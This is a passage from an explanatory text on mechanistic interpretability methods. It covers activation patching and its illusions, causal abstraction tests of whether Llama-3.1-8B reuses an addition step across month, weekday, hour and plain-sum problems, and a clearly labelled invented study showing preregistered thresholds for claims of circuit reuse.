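The algebra suggests splitting the direction into the part that later components can read and the part they can't, then patching along each separately. In the example, neither patch works, because patching along the unreadable part changes a number that nothing reads, and patching along the readable part replaces 0 with 0. For the neurons of an MLP block, researchers can make this split exactly, because the neurons affect the rest of the model only through one weight matrix, and any direction that the matrix maps to zero is unreadable.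 If the effect disappears when researchers patch along only the readable part, the original patch depended on information that the block doesn't pass on. Two further checks are to patch the whole component and to see whether the patched activation has values that occur on ordinary prompts.

Makelov and colleagues found the problem in real models too. On the indirect-object task, they used optimisation to search an MLP layer for a direction whose patch changed the answer. The direction they found appeared to encode the names' positions, although earlier circuit analysis had found that this layer contributed very little. Such a search is especially prone to this problem because it selects directions for their effect on the output, whatever pathway produces that effect. Patching a direction can still work, provided that other evidence supports it. The researchers also found a direction for the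 same information in the residual stream, and further experiments supported its role in the model's computation.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but credit the examples with advancing the field.

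Part of the disagreement is about how to describe a component that has no overall effect. Makelov and colleagues note that it can equally be seen as containing two signals that cancel out. They doubt that this usually happens, because their results would then imply that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components contains such a pair. Cancellation is possible, since different layers often have opposing effects, so a direction isn't proven meaningless just because the whole component has no effect. But reuse is a claim about what the model normally does. If two signals always cancel on ordinary prompts, patching one of them doesn't show that the model normally uses that component to reach its answer.

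### Restoring the answer instead of the reasoning

Restoration can also succeed because the candidate comes too late in the model. In an extreme case, copying the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer would give a recovery of exactly 1 on any task, because that vector already determines the answer. A late head that writes "March" to the output could score almost as well without doing any addition.

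The risk arises because restoration copies the candidate's finished output, so the candidate doesn't have to compute anything during the test. To find out whether it does the reasoning, researchers can restore its inputs instead. In the seven-month lease problem, they would give the candidate the clean signals for "June" and "nine", keep any sum computed earlier at its corrupted value, and let the candidate run. If it does the addition, it should produce 15. If it only relays a sum or an answer from earlier components, it will still relay the wrong one.

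Researchers can also use path patching to separate the candidate's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later components. Suppose restoring the candidate gives a recovery of 0.9, which falls to 0.1 when the restored output reaches the logits directly but not the later components. Most of the effect then passes through those components, as expected if they convert a sum into a month. If the recovery stays near 0.9, the candidate produces the answer mainly through its direct effect on the logits. A stronger test copies the candidate's output into a different kind of problem, where the same intermediate value should produce a new answer.

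Some of the 86% recovery from Saha Roy's heads could come from heads that write out a choice made earlier. Of the 40 heads for a code's first letter, 14 are in the last eight layers, and the highest-ranked one is in the final layer. Other heads appear to help make the choice, and blocking their attention is a partial way to check this. Preventing one head in layer 28 from attending to the relevant region of the code list removed 70% of the head's effect, while blocking its attention to comparable text elsewhere removed none.

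The shared features that Wang and colleagues tested also come from the answer position, so they could encode the answer letter. To check, the researchers gave each model the letters A to D alone and recorded which features became active. When they left those features out of the ablation, an average of 99.7% of its effect remained, so features that respond to reading a letter don't explain the effect. But the features active when a model reads "B" may not be the ones that lead it to output "B", so the shared features might still encode the finished answer.

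### Formal tests and changing scores

Early circuit studies usually devised their own tests, which made their results hard to compare. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned the requirements into statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. The paper applied these tests to six published circuits. Those that researchers had built into a model met the ideal standards, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. The first result supports the tests, because the structure of those circuits was already known. The second means that publication alone was a poor guide to whether a circuit was complete.

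Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation method could greatly alter a circuit's score. They argued that the choice of ablation partly determines the task the circuit has to perform. A circuit doesn't have to supply information that the replacement values still carry.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) made comparisons easier by introducing a benchmark with common tasks and models. It scores circuits at a range of sizes, so the result doesn't depend on one cut-off. It also separates two measures that can be mixed together in a single recovery score. The first rewards circuits for higher performance. The second penalises any departure from the full model's behaviour, including performing better than it, and is the one needed to support a claim about the model's own mechanism.

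Recovery scores still depend on method, even with common benchmarks. In the 2026 study of word frequency, for example, the size of a circuit's advantage on its own frequency band changed with the replacement values. Interpreting a recovery score therefore requires knowing the corrupted prompts, the replacement values, and which positions and connections the researchers restored. Researchers should keep these choices fixed when they compare prompt families, or they could mistake an effect of the method for a difference in mechanism.

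## Showing that the shared components carry the same step of reasoning

A frozen candidate can be necessary and sufficient on two prompt families and still carry out a different step in each. Suppose an MLP block passes both tests on month problems and on plain sums. It might compute 14 on the sums but look up "February" from "six" and "August" on the month problems. Removing the block would break both tasks. Restoring its output would repair both, because each restored output comes from a prompt of the same family. Neither test checks whether later components use the two outputs in the same way.

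Researchers can test whether the shared components carry the same step of reasoning by moving an intermediate value from one family of prompts to the other. They first state the algorithm they think the model uses, including this value. They then copy the part of the activation that should hold the value from a prompt in one family into a prompt in the other, and check whether the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. If they choose prompts for which the predicted answer is wrong for both, general disruption is unlikely to produce it.

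### A sum moved between two families

A model could answer "What month is six months after August?" by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. If it uses the same addition step for plain sums, replacing the 14 in the month prompt with the 17 from "9 + 8 =" should lead later components to produce May. Neither prompt produces May on its own, so the model has to combine the sum from one with the conversion from the other.

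Moving the value in the opposite direction, from the month prompt into "20 + 5 =", shows how the model adds months. If it adds normally, the answer should change from 25 to 14. If it adds modulo 12, returning to 1 after 12 like the hours on a clock, it never represents 14, and the answer should change to 2.

| Prompt that supplies the value | Its own answer | New answer to the plain sum if the model adds normally | If it adds modulo 12 |
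|---|---|---|---|
| "What month is one month after January?" | February | 2 | 2 |
| "What month is six months after August?" | February | 14 | 2 |
| "What month is eighteen months after August?" | February | 26 | 2 |

The January prompt can't distinguish the two algorithms, but the other two prompts can. Because all three prompts have the same answer, a patch that carried only the finished answer would have the same effect each time. If the patch instead changes the plain sum to 2, 14 and 26, it must be carrying something the model computed before it reached "February".

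A failed swap is harder to interpret. If the plain sum stays at 25, the model may use separate mechanisms. But the researchers may also have copied the wrong part of the activation, or the model may encode the same sum differently in the two families.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the formal version of this test. It compares the network with a causal model, which lists an algorithm's variables and says how to compute each one from the others. For the month problems, the variables are the starting month's number, the number of months to add, their sum *S*, and the month that comes out. Researchers pair a variable such as *S* with a part *F* of the network's activations, then make the same swap in both. For an original prompt *o* and a source prompt *c*, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

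network(*o*, with *F* taken from *c*) = algorithm(*o*, with *S* taken from *c*)

for every pair of prompts in the test. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, use this definition. The swap is called an interchange intervention, and the share of pairs on which the two outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Carrying the same step of reasoning is a stricter standard than giving the same answers. Adding normally and then converting the sum to a month gives the same answer as adding modulo 12 on every prompt run without intervention. The two algorithms differ only when researchers move the intermediate value from one prompt to another. The measured accuracy also depends on which pairs of prompts they test, because both algorithms would get the same score if every sum were 12 or less.

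The sum may be spread over many of an activation's numbers, so researchers need a way to find it. Distributed alignment search trains a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix *R*, so that swapping the activation along them produces the answers the algorithm predicts. The network's own weights stay fixed. If *h*ₒ is the activation on the original prompt and *h*꜀ the activation on the source prompt, the new activation is

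*h* = *h*ₒ + *R*(*R*ᵀ*h*꜀ − *R*ᵀ*h*ₒ)

This search, like the one Makelov and colleagues examined, can activate a dormant pathway, so high accuracy on the training pairs is weak evidence by itself.

### Months, weekdays and hours in Llama-3.1-8B

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues ran the test in both directions on Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks were adding months to a month, days to a weekday and hours to a time on the 24-hour clock, along with plain sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. The model answered 97% of the sums correctly, but only 65% to 71% of the other problems, which went up to two full cycles. On the month problems, it was always right when the answer fell in the same year, but its accuracy dropped to 55% when it had to continue into the next year.

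The researchers trained a separate search for each task to find where the model combines the two numbers. They trained only on prompts that the model answered correctly and tested each search on 512 further pairs. They looked at the last token of the prompt. Just before the MLP block in layer 18, they could swap the starting month with 93% accuracy and the number of months with 98%. Just after the block, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points, but they could now swap the answer with 85% accuracy. The weekday and hour problems showed a similar pattern. In plain sums, swapping either number worked only 62% to 64% of the time, while swapping the answer worked 97%.

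This shows only that the same layer matters for each task. Feucht and colleagues then copied activations between tasks, using the directions found for the two tasks together. They hadn't trained any of these directions on cross-task pairs, so the results are a real test of the prediction.

When they copied from plain sums into month problems, the model gave the predicted month about as often as it answered comparable month problems correctly without intervention. Accuracy was at least 40% for months, weekdays and hours. In the month and weekday problems, the patch didn't make the model output the sum itself, which suggests that later components processed the copied value as they would a sum the model had computed itself.

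In the other direction, copying activations from month problems into plain sums produced the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases and never produced a month. Two month problems with the answer March but sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, which fits normal addition but not addition modulo 12. The patch also recovered the right sum in 63% of cases where the model had answered the month problem wrongly. For example, it could produce 30 from "twenty months after October". The model had often added correctly but then failed to convert the sum to a month.

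The figure of more than 60% includes answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. In the many remaining cases, the model didn't give the predicted number, perhaps because the directions captured the sum imperfectly or because the model sometimes computes the answer another way. The evidence for a shared addition step is therefore strong for many month prompts, but it doesn't show that the model uses this step for all of them.

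The weekday results need more caution because it isn't obvious how to number the weekdays. The researchers expected Monday to be 1, but values copied from weekday problems into sums came out 4 too high. They then assumed Monday was 5 when copying in the opposite direction, and this predicted the results reasonably well. In a later experiment, however, they got the most consistent results by setting Saturday to 0, which makes Monday 2. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the weekdays. Choosing a numbering after seeing the results makes it easier for the algorithm to fit them.

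### Numbers as positions on circles

Feucht and colleagues found months arranged in a circle at the position of the starting month. A model could use such a circle to reach the answer by rotating from August to February. At the last token, though, they couldn't reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25, well after the MLP block in layer 18 had combined the two numbers.

Instead, the model represents the sum on several circles that have nothing to do with the calendar. A circle with period *T* records the remainder after dividing by *T*, and the position of a number *n* is given by sin(2π*n*/*T*) and cos(2π*n*/*T*). The researchers found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the same work, shows how the model can add 6 and 8 on each circle separately:

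| Period | 6 | 8 | Sum on this circle | Other sums at the same position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12, 16, 18 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4, 9, 19 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4, 24, 34 |

These three circles together determine only the last digit, so they can't distinguish 14 from 4 or 24. The larger circles can, but 14 and 114 have the same position on all six circles, which may explain why the patched sums were sometimes 100 too high. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent hundreds when it works with months.

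The researchers also changed the positions on these circles, because finding the circles with a probe doesn't show that the model uses them. They set the sum in month, weekday and hour problems using directions from probes trained only on plain sums. On average, the answers moved to the predicted ones, which is further evidence that plain sums and calendar problems share a code.

But this worked only after they made the circles ten times larger than normal, and results varied by prompt. The intervention mostly failed on "Three months after January" but worked for most target sums on "Seven months after January". Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. An activation this extreme may show what the model can respond to rather than what it normally uses. The patches between tasks are better evidence because they used values from real prompts.

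### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues picked out 28 neurons in layer 18's MLP block, about 0.2% of the block's total, that write mainly along the directions holding the answer to plain sums. They chose the cut-off by eye. Because they selected the neurons on sums, the other tasks test a candidate fixed in advance. The table gives accuracy on problems within one cycle.

| Task | Untouched model | 28 neurons set to zero | All other neurons in the block set to zero | Chance |
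|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

Zeroing the 28 neurons reduced accuracy much more than zeroing the thousands of others in the block, so the size of the intervention can't explain the loss. But accuracy remained well above chance, and the model still answered half the questions about hours correctly. The neurons are therefore important in all four tasks, but the model can sometimes answer without them.

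Zeroing the neurons also lowered accuracy on new wordings, although the model already answered some of these poorly. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 50.0% on one new weekday question, and from 18.8% to 13.2% on a question about the month in which a pregnant woman will give birth. Guessing would give 8.3% on the birth-month question, so it provides very little evidence either way.

Each neuron's activity rises and falls with the sum, following the period of the circle it writes to. Two of the neurons form the circle with period 2, which distinguishes odd sums from even ones. If the proposed mechanism is right, removing just these two should make the model confuse neighbouring months while leaving its answers roughly right. Removing them did shift some of the probability from the correct month to the months on either side. General damage would be unlikely to produce such a specific mistake.

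The tasks use the same neurons, which encode the result in the same way, but the neurons receive the two numbers somewhat differently in each task. In this type of MLP block, a neuron computes two weighted combinations of the incoming vector and multiplies them. For hour problems, 17 of the 28 neurons took the starting time mainly from one combination and the number of hours from the other. For plain sums, both combinations responded to both numbers.

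Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only problems that require adding forwards. They didn't ask it questions such as "What month is four months before July?" or how many months separate two dates. They also didn't determine how the model converts the sum to a month, so their experiments support reuse of the addition step but provide little evidence about whether the tasks share the conversion that follows.

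### Addition in unexpected contexts

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports related evidence from a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A learned feature was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It was active on "36 + 59", but also in texts with no explicit sum, such as a reference list in which the model had to predict the year of a journal's 36th volume. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the model could get the year by adding 36 to 1959. The researchers intervened on such features and reported that the model's answers changed in these contexts too.

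The contexts are much less alike than calendar problems and plain sums, so a shared answer format is an unlikely explanation. However, the researchers found the feature using a replacement model of the kind described by Ameisen and colleagues, which may compute its outputs differently from the original model. The replacement model also copies its attention patterns from the original, so it can't explain how the model worked out that 36 and 1959 were the numbers to add. And the feature covers only one entry in an addition table, for numbers ending in 6 and 9. Finding it in two contexts supports reuse of that entry, but a claim about addition in general would need the same result for many other pairs of digits.

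### Finding the right rule in a logic problem

An intermediate value doesn't have to be a number. *A Implies B*, a later version of the 2024 logic study by Hong and colleagues, studies how a model locates one rule among several. A typical problem gives the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", along with the truth values of A, B and D. To find the truth value of C, the model writes a short proof that starts with the relevant fact.

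In Gemma-2-9B, the study found 13 attention heads that appear to work in four stages. The first group of heads locates the rule that the question asks about, the second moves this information to the final position, the third finds the relevant facts, and the last chooses the fact to write. The study kept these heads' normal activations and gave every other head its activation from a prompt with a different question. This preserved 94% of the model's preference for the right answer. When the study left any one group out of the 13 heads, the preference was at most 17% of its normal strength and usually reversed.

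To check what the rule-locating heads do, the study swapped only the order of the two rules. If these heads find a rule by matching the question against each position, patching in the matching information from the reordered prompt should direct them to the wrong rule. The model's preference did shift towards the answer for the other rule, and the rule-locating heads had the largest effects. C has the same truth value in either order, so, as with the three February prompts, the patch couldn't have worked by copying the answer.

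Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B both reused their rule-locating heads when a later step of the proof required a rule, and they also reused the heads that make the final choice. This shows reuse between two steps of one problem, but not across prompt families, because all the problems followed the same template. A stronger test would state the rules in ordinary sentences, for example about alarms and locked doors, and check whether a rule position copied from a symbolic problem makes the same heads attend to the corresponding sentence.

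The study also found the four groups in a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, along with heads that respond to "and" and "or". In that model, some of the fact-finding heads influence the answer directly instead of through the final group. Finding the same groups in both models suggests that different models learn similar solutions, but it isn't evidence that any one model reuses a mechanism across prompts. The study's descriptions of what the heads do rest mainly on where they attend, and it did not test longer chains of rules.

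### When several algorithms fit

A proposed algorithm may match the results of every swap and still not be the one the model uses. Llama-3.1-8B could have memorised that "six" and "August" go with 14, or it could count up six steps from 8. Both procedures would produce a 14 that later components convert to February, so both would match the results of swaps between month problems and plain sums. Those swaps show that the model represents sums in the same way for both tasks, but not how it calculates them.

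In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that this problem is common in small networks trained on simple logical functions. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and several algorithms could fit the same network. These networks were small enough to search thoroughly. In a language model, researchers usually test one algorithm they thought of in advance, so they may never find others that also fit.

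The method for finding the intermediate value can cause a more serious problem. An early layer might store "six" and "August" before the model has added them. If researchers allow any mathematical function as the map between activations and the algorithm's variables, the map itself could compute the sum from the two words. To insert a sum of 17, it could then produce an activation that means "eight months after September". The model would answer "May", and the swap would seem to show that the layer contains the sum when it doesn't.

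Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain assumptions, an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm. In their experiments, flexible maps achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network implements an algorithm, unless the map is too simple to perform the computation itself.

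The most direct way to keep the map from doing the computation itself is to restrict it. Feucht and colleagues allowed only a linear swap along at most 16 directions for each task, out of the model's 4,096 activation dimensions. Even a map this limited could do the addition if the model stored the two numbers along two straight lines, because a single direction could then track their sum before the model had added them. But such a map should also work in earlier layers, and in Llama-3.1-8B the answer became easy to swap only around layer 18. Running the same search on a model with random weights would be another check.

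Testing on a new family also makes it harder for a flexible map to succeed by fitting each task separately. Such a map could use one code for month problems and another for sums. But it would be less likely to predict what happens when someone copies a value from one task to the other, unless the researchers also fitted it to such pairs. So it matters that Feucht and colleagues trained their directions and probes without cross-task examples.

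The most informative tests are those where the remaining algorithms would produce different results. Moving the value from "six months after August" into a plain sum distinguishes normal addition from addition modulo 12. Removing the two neurons for odd and even sums helps distinguish addition on circles from counting upwards, because a model that counted in steps would not be expected to confuse 14 with 13 and 15 without those neurons. A memorised table is harder to exclude, because the model could store its entries as positions on the same circles. Testing more sums than the model could memorise would help.

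This objection weakens some claims of reuse more than others. If normal addition, counting and a memorised table all pass the same swaps, researchers can still conclude that the model produces sums for month problems and plain sums in a common code that later components use, but they can't yet say which procedure produces them. To show that the two tasks share the whole procedure, researchers need both successful swaps and evidence about the components that do the calculation, such as the activity of the 28 neurons.

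### Reasoning written out over many tokens

The experiments above mostly concern a value that the model computes before it writes its next token. Models can also write out intermediate steps, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Two written solutions rarely have the same length, so the twelfth token may be a number in one and a comma in the other. A position in one solution may have no match in the other, so researchers can't patch between them position by position.

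In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) deal with this by copying activations from every position in the written reasoning into a single position. They gave 32 short arithmetic word problems to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. It solved 21 with written reasoning and 10 when it answered directly. Both kinds of answer used the phrase "The answer is", so the researchers patched activations into the position in the direct answer where the model was about to give the number.

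Copying one head's output at a time had no meaningful effect, so they grouped the tokens by part of speech, such as nouns and numbers, and chose the three heads with the strongest effect in each group. They then copied the outputs of all the chosen heads together. They measured the result with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and at most about 0.69. The divergence between the direct answer and the answer after written reasoning fell from 0.39 to 0.24 on average.

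The test most relevant to reuse involved copying activations from a different problem's written solution. This also moved the model's direct answer towards the one it gives after reasoning, though by less. Random activations did not produce the same improvement. Dura and colleagues conclude that the heads carry partly reusable signals that support reasoning.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. If one problem's reasoning contains a sum of 14, copying that sum into another problem should push the answer towards a number calculated from 14. The test instead measured whether the model moved towards the right probabilities for the second problem. A general signal that a number should come next could produce that shift without carrying any step of the calculation.

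They also chose the heads separately for each pair of problems, using the same problem they then tested them on, so the result doesn't show that one fixed set of heads works across problems. The random control also went through a selection step, but with fewer options, because there was only one random activation for each head, while the real activations came from several groups of tokens.

The ablation results have a similar weakness. The model solved none of the 32 problems using written reasoning when the researchers set the chosen heads to zero, and 12 when they removed randomly selected heads instead. But it solved only 4 when they removed heads selected for their response to random activations, so much of the damage may come from removing heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. Dura and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen heads also support other functions, such as keeping the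 example in the prompt separate from the problem and producing a number in the right place.

When a model writes out its reasoning, a test of reuse has to separate the values the model computes internally from those it reads in its own text. Suppose a model writes "August is month 8, and 8 + 6 = 14, so the answer is February". Once it has written "14", every later position can read that number from the text. If researchers change the written "14" to "17" and the model then answers "May", they have shown that it uses the written number, but not which components did the addition.

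To test those components, researchers would copy in the internal value from a plain addition problem with a sum of 17, at the position where the model is about to write its own sum. If the two kinds of problem share the addition step, the model should write "17" and go on to "May". They could then repeat the patch while forcing the model to write "14". An answer of "February" would mean that the rest of the solution relies on the written number, while "May" would mean that the internal value also reaches the answer without going through the text.

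## A complete test worked through with numbers

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model uses one mechanism for transitive comparison across height, age, price and made-up relations such as "more blick than". For example, the model might infer from "Anna is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Carl" that Anna is taller than Carl. The study and its results are invented, but many of its rules come from published work.

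### The claim and what would refute it

Three names are too few to show that a model links the two sentences. Anna appears only as the taller person and Carl only as the shorter one, so a model could pick Anna from one sentence alone. Such end items are easier for trained networks. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025), a small transformer trained only on neighbouring pairs did better on new pairs that included one.

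The researchers therefore use orders of six items, described in five shuffled sentences. They ask only about the second to fifth items, and only about pairs that no sentence compares directly. Each of these four items is greater in one sentence and lesser in another. The orders are random, so knowing what a lamp usually costs doesn't help.

The claim is that the same attention heads give each item a place in the order, whatever relation orders the items, and that later components compare the places of the two items named in the question. An item's place is the intermediate value, which the researchers can move between prompts. One prompt ranks a vase, a lamp, a clock, a chair, a mug and a pen from most to least expensive, then asks, "Which costs more, the chair or the lamp?" The right answer is the lamp, because it is second and the chair is fourth.

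At the word "lamp", the researchers replace the part of the heads' output that should encode place in the order. They take the replacement from the second name in a question about height, where the order from tallest to shortest is Anna, Ben, Carl, Dan, Eve, Finn. They always use the second name because the model can't determine whether a name is the right answer until it has processed both.

| Question that supplies the signal | Second name's place | Is it the right answer? | New answer if the signal is a place | New answer if it marks the right answer |
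|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Who is taller, Eve or Carl?" | 3 | Yes | Lamp | Lamp |
| "Who is shorter, Carl or Eve?" | 5 | Yes | Chair | Lamp |
| "Who is shorter, Eve or Carl?" | 3 | No | Lamp | Chair |
| "Who is taller, Carl or Eve?" | 5 | No | Chair | Chair |

If the heads carry places, Eve's signal should put the lamp behind the chair even when Eve was the right answer to her own question. If they only mark which name to output, the lamp should remain the answer in that case.

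### Prompt families and the mastery filter

Prompt families are the unit of replication, so the researchers write many of them and divide them before running any intervention.

| Set | Height | Age | Price | Invented relations | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Choose the heads and find the directions that hold the place |
| Tuning | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Settle the replacement values and estimate how much families differ |
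| Test | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Reach the verdict |

The search picks 14 of the model's 1,024 heads and four directions within their output. The researchers freeze both. They don't use price or the invented relations until the test.

The researchers write 300 problems for each test family. To pass the mastery filter, the model has to answer every reworded and reversed version correctly, and show no preference between the two answers when a linking sentence is missing. The researchers also state in each prompt which item has a red tag, so they can ask "Which has the red tag, the chair or the lamp?" This control question uses the same sentences and the same two possible answers, but the model doesn't need to work out the order to answer it. They keep a problem only if the model answers its control question correctly by about the same margin as the ordering question.

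| Relation | Problems written | Passed the mastery filter | Also had a matched control | Used in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 3,600 | 2,196 | 1,812 | 1,200 |
| Age | 3,600 | 2,088 | 1,704 | 1,200 |
| Price | 3,600 | 1,944 | 1,596 | 1,200 |
| Invented | 3,600 | 1,590 | 1,416 | 1,200 |

The test uses 100 problems from each family, chosen at random from those that passed the mastery filter. Only 44% of the problems with invented relations passed, compared with 61% of those about height, so any conclusion covers a narrower range of invented-relation problems.

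### Thresholds and sample size

| Measure | Calculation, in percentage points | Reuse requires a lower limit above |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Share of the logit difference lost when the 14 heads take average values, minus the share lost with a matched random set | 50 |
| Sufficiency | Share restored when the heads' clean activations go into a prompt with the opposite order | 50 |
| Specificity | Necessity on comparison questions minus necessity on red-tag questions | 30 |
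| Moved place | Rate of switching to the chair with signals from place 5, minus the rate with signals from place 3 | 30 |

The limits come from 95% confidence intervals across the 12 families for each relation. This gives 16 cells, all of which must pass before the researchers can claim reuse across the four relations. Directions fitted to shuffled places must also produce less than half of the moved-place effect.

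A fifth measure, moved answer, is the switching rate with signals from wrong answers minus the rate with signals from right answers. If its lower limit is above 30 and the upper limit for specificity is below 15 in every relation, the researchers will conclude that these heads belong to shared output machinery.

These thresholds are partly a matter of judgement. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose measures of necessity, sufficiency and specificity, but say that thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and need calibration. They also say that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, so a threshold of 90 would reject most known circuits. A threshold of 10 would accept heads that play a minor part.

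The tuning results determine the sample size. Suppose effects have a standard deviation of 10 points between families and 40 points between prompts within a family, and every true effect is 20 points above its threshold. With six families per relation, a real mechanism would pass a given cell about 95% of the time. If the 16 cells were independent, it would pass all of them less than half the time. With 12 families, the intervals shrink to about ±7 points, and it would pass all 16 more than 99% of the time. Six tuning families give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the true chance of passing could be lower.

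### Why the rules come before the test results

The researchers could reasonably have chosen other replacement values, thresholds or measures. If they tried 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such choices matter for one task, indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published implementations, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers were responsible for the behaviour and how large the circuit was. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common to late layers.

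Standardising the evaluation metric, the most influential choice, lowered the disagreement only to 59.4%. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Random circuits disagreed more often (38.2%), so the searches did find something real. The study covers one small model and one task, but it shows how easily a researcher who has seen the results could find settings that support a preferred conclusion.

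A promising early result can also disappear on the test prompts. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found an effect of +0.0018 on the selection prompts, with an interval that excluded zero, but an effect of −0.0006 on the test prompts, with an interval that included zero. Eftekharizadeh had committed to evaluating the test prompts only once, so the test result was final.

The invented study's remaining safeguards come from two other papers. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) sets out a claim for each possible outcome in advance and archives a digital fingerprint of the criteria before any measurements. Its protocol can be amended only before the data it governs exist. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) adds a third outcome, unscoreable, to passing and failing. A prediction is unscoreable if a check on the validity of an intervention fails, and it is never converted into a pass or a failure. In the comparison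 study, a moved-place cell is unscoreable if the shuffled-label edits are less than half or more than twice the size of the real ones.

### Results that support reuse

In each results table, the brackets give 95% intervals.

| Relation | Necessity | Sufficiency | Specificity | Moved place | Moved answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 76 (70 to 82) | 81 (75 to 87) | 68 (61 to 75) | 58 (51 to 65) | 4 (−2 to 10) |
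| Age | 73 (66 to 80) | 78 (71 to 85) | 64 (57 to 71) | 55 (48 to 62) | 6 (−1 to 13) |
| Price | 70 (63 to 77) | 74 (67 to 81) | 61 (53 to 69) | 49 (42 to 56) | 5 (−2 to 12) |
| Invented | 64 (56 to 72) | 69 (61 to 77) | 54 (46 to 62) | 41 (33 to 49) | 7 (0 to 14) |

All 16 cells pass, and the shuffled-label directions produce less than half the effect. The deciding cell is moved place for invented relations, where the lower limit of 33 is just above the threshold. If that limit had been 28, the researchers could have claimed reuse across height, age and price, but not across all four relations.

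This cell is also the most informative. The researchers fitted the directions on height, where a model may have learned associations between tall people and certain words. It has no such associations for a made-up relation, yet a place taken from a height prompt still changes the answer as predicted.

Passing the test doesn't show that the heads are the model's only way to compare items, or that the model works out each item's rank the same way every time. It might follow the sentences from one end of the order in height problems and count how many items each one is above in price problems. Both methods would produce a rank that the same later components could use.

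### Results that support only shared output machinery

| Relation | Necessity | Sufficiency | Specificity | Moved place | Moved answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 78 (71 to 85) | 88 (82 to 94) | 5 (−2 to 12) | 3 (−3 to 9) | 71 (64 to 78) |
| Age | 76 (69 to 83) | 86 (80 to 92) | 3 (−4 to 10) | 2 (−4 to 8) | 69 (62 to 76) |
| Price | 75 (68 to 82) | 85 (78 to 92) | 4 (−3 to 11) | 1 (−5 to 7) | 70 (63 to 77) |
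| Invented | 74 (67 to 81) | 84 (77 to 91) | 2 (−5 to 9) | 2 (−5 to 9) | 66 (58 to 74) |

Removing the heads does almost as much damage to red-tag questions, which don't require the order, as to questions that do. Someone who ran only the necessity and sufficiency tests would have reported a shared comparison mechanism, because both scores are higher here, for every relation, than in the results that support reuse.

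Low specificity alone could mean either that the heads matter for almost everything or that they help produce the output. The moved-answer column distinguishes the two. For height, the score is 71, so copying a signal from a wrong answer makes the model reject the lamp far more often than copying one from a right answer, regardless of the item's place. The heads therefore carry the choice of name to the output.

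The model may still have a shared comparison mechanism in earlier components. To check, the researchers would have to find the components that affect these heads and run a new test.

### Results that leave the question open

| Relation | Necessity | Sufficiency | Specificity | Moved place | Moved answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 74 (67 to 81) | 77 (70 to 84) | 62 (55 to 69) | 52 (45 to 59) | 5 (−2 to 12) |
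| Age | 68 (61 to 75) | 71 (64 to 78) | 55 (47 to 63) | 33 (21 to 45) | 8 (0 to 16) |
| Price | 31 (22 to 40) | 66 (58 to 74) | 24 (15 to 33) | 35 (22 to 48) | 6 (−3 to 15) |
| Invented | 59 (51 to 67) | 62 (54 to 70) | 45 (37 to 53) | 24 (10 to 38) | 9 (−1 to 19) |

Height passes every test, but the researchers used height to choose the heads. The deciding results are the moved-place scores for the other three relations. Each score's interval includes the threshold of 30, so the data are consistent with either a pass or a failure. The low moved-answer scores rule out the verdict of shared output machinery, which was written in advance, so the only permitted conclusion is that reuse across relations has not been established.

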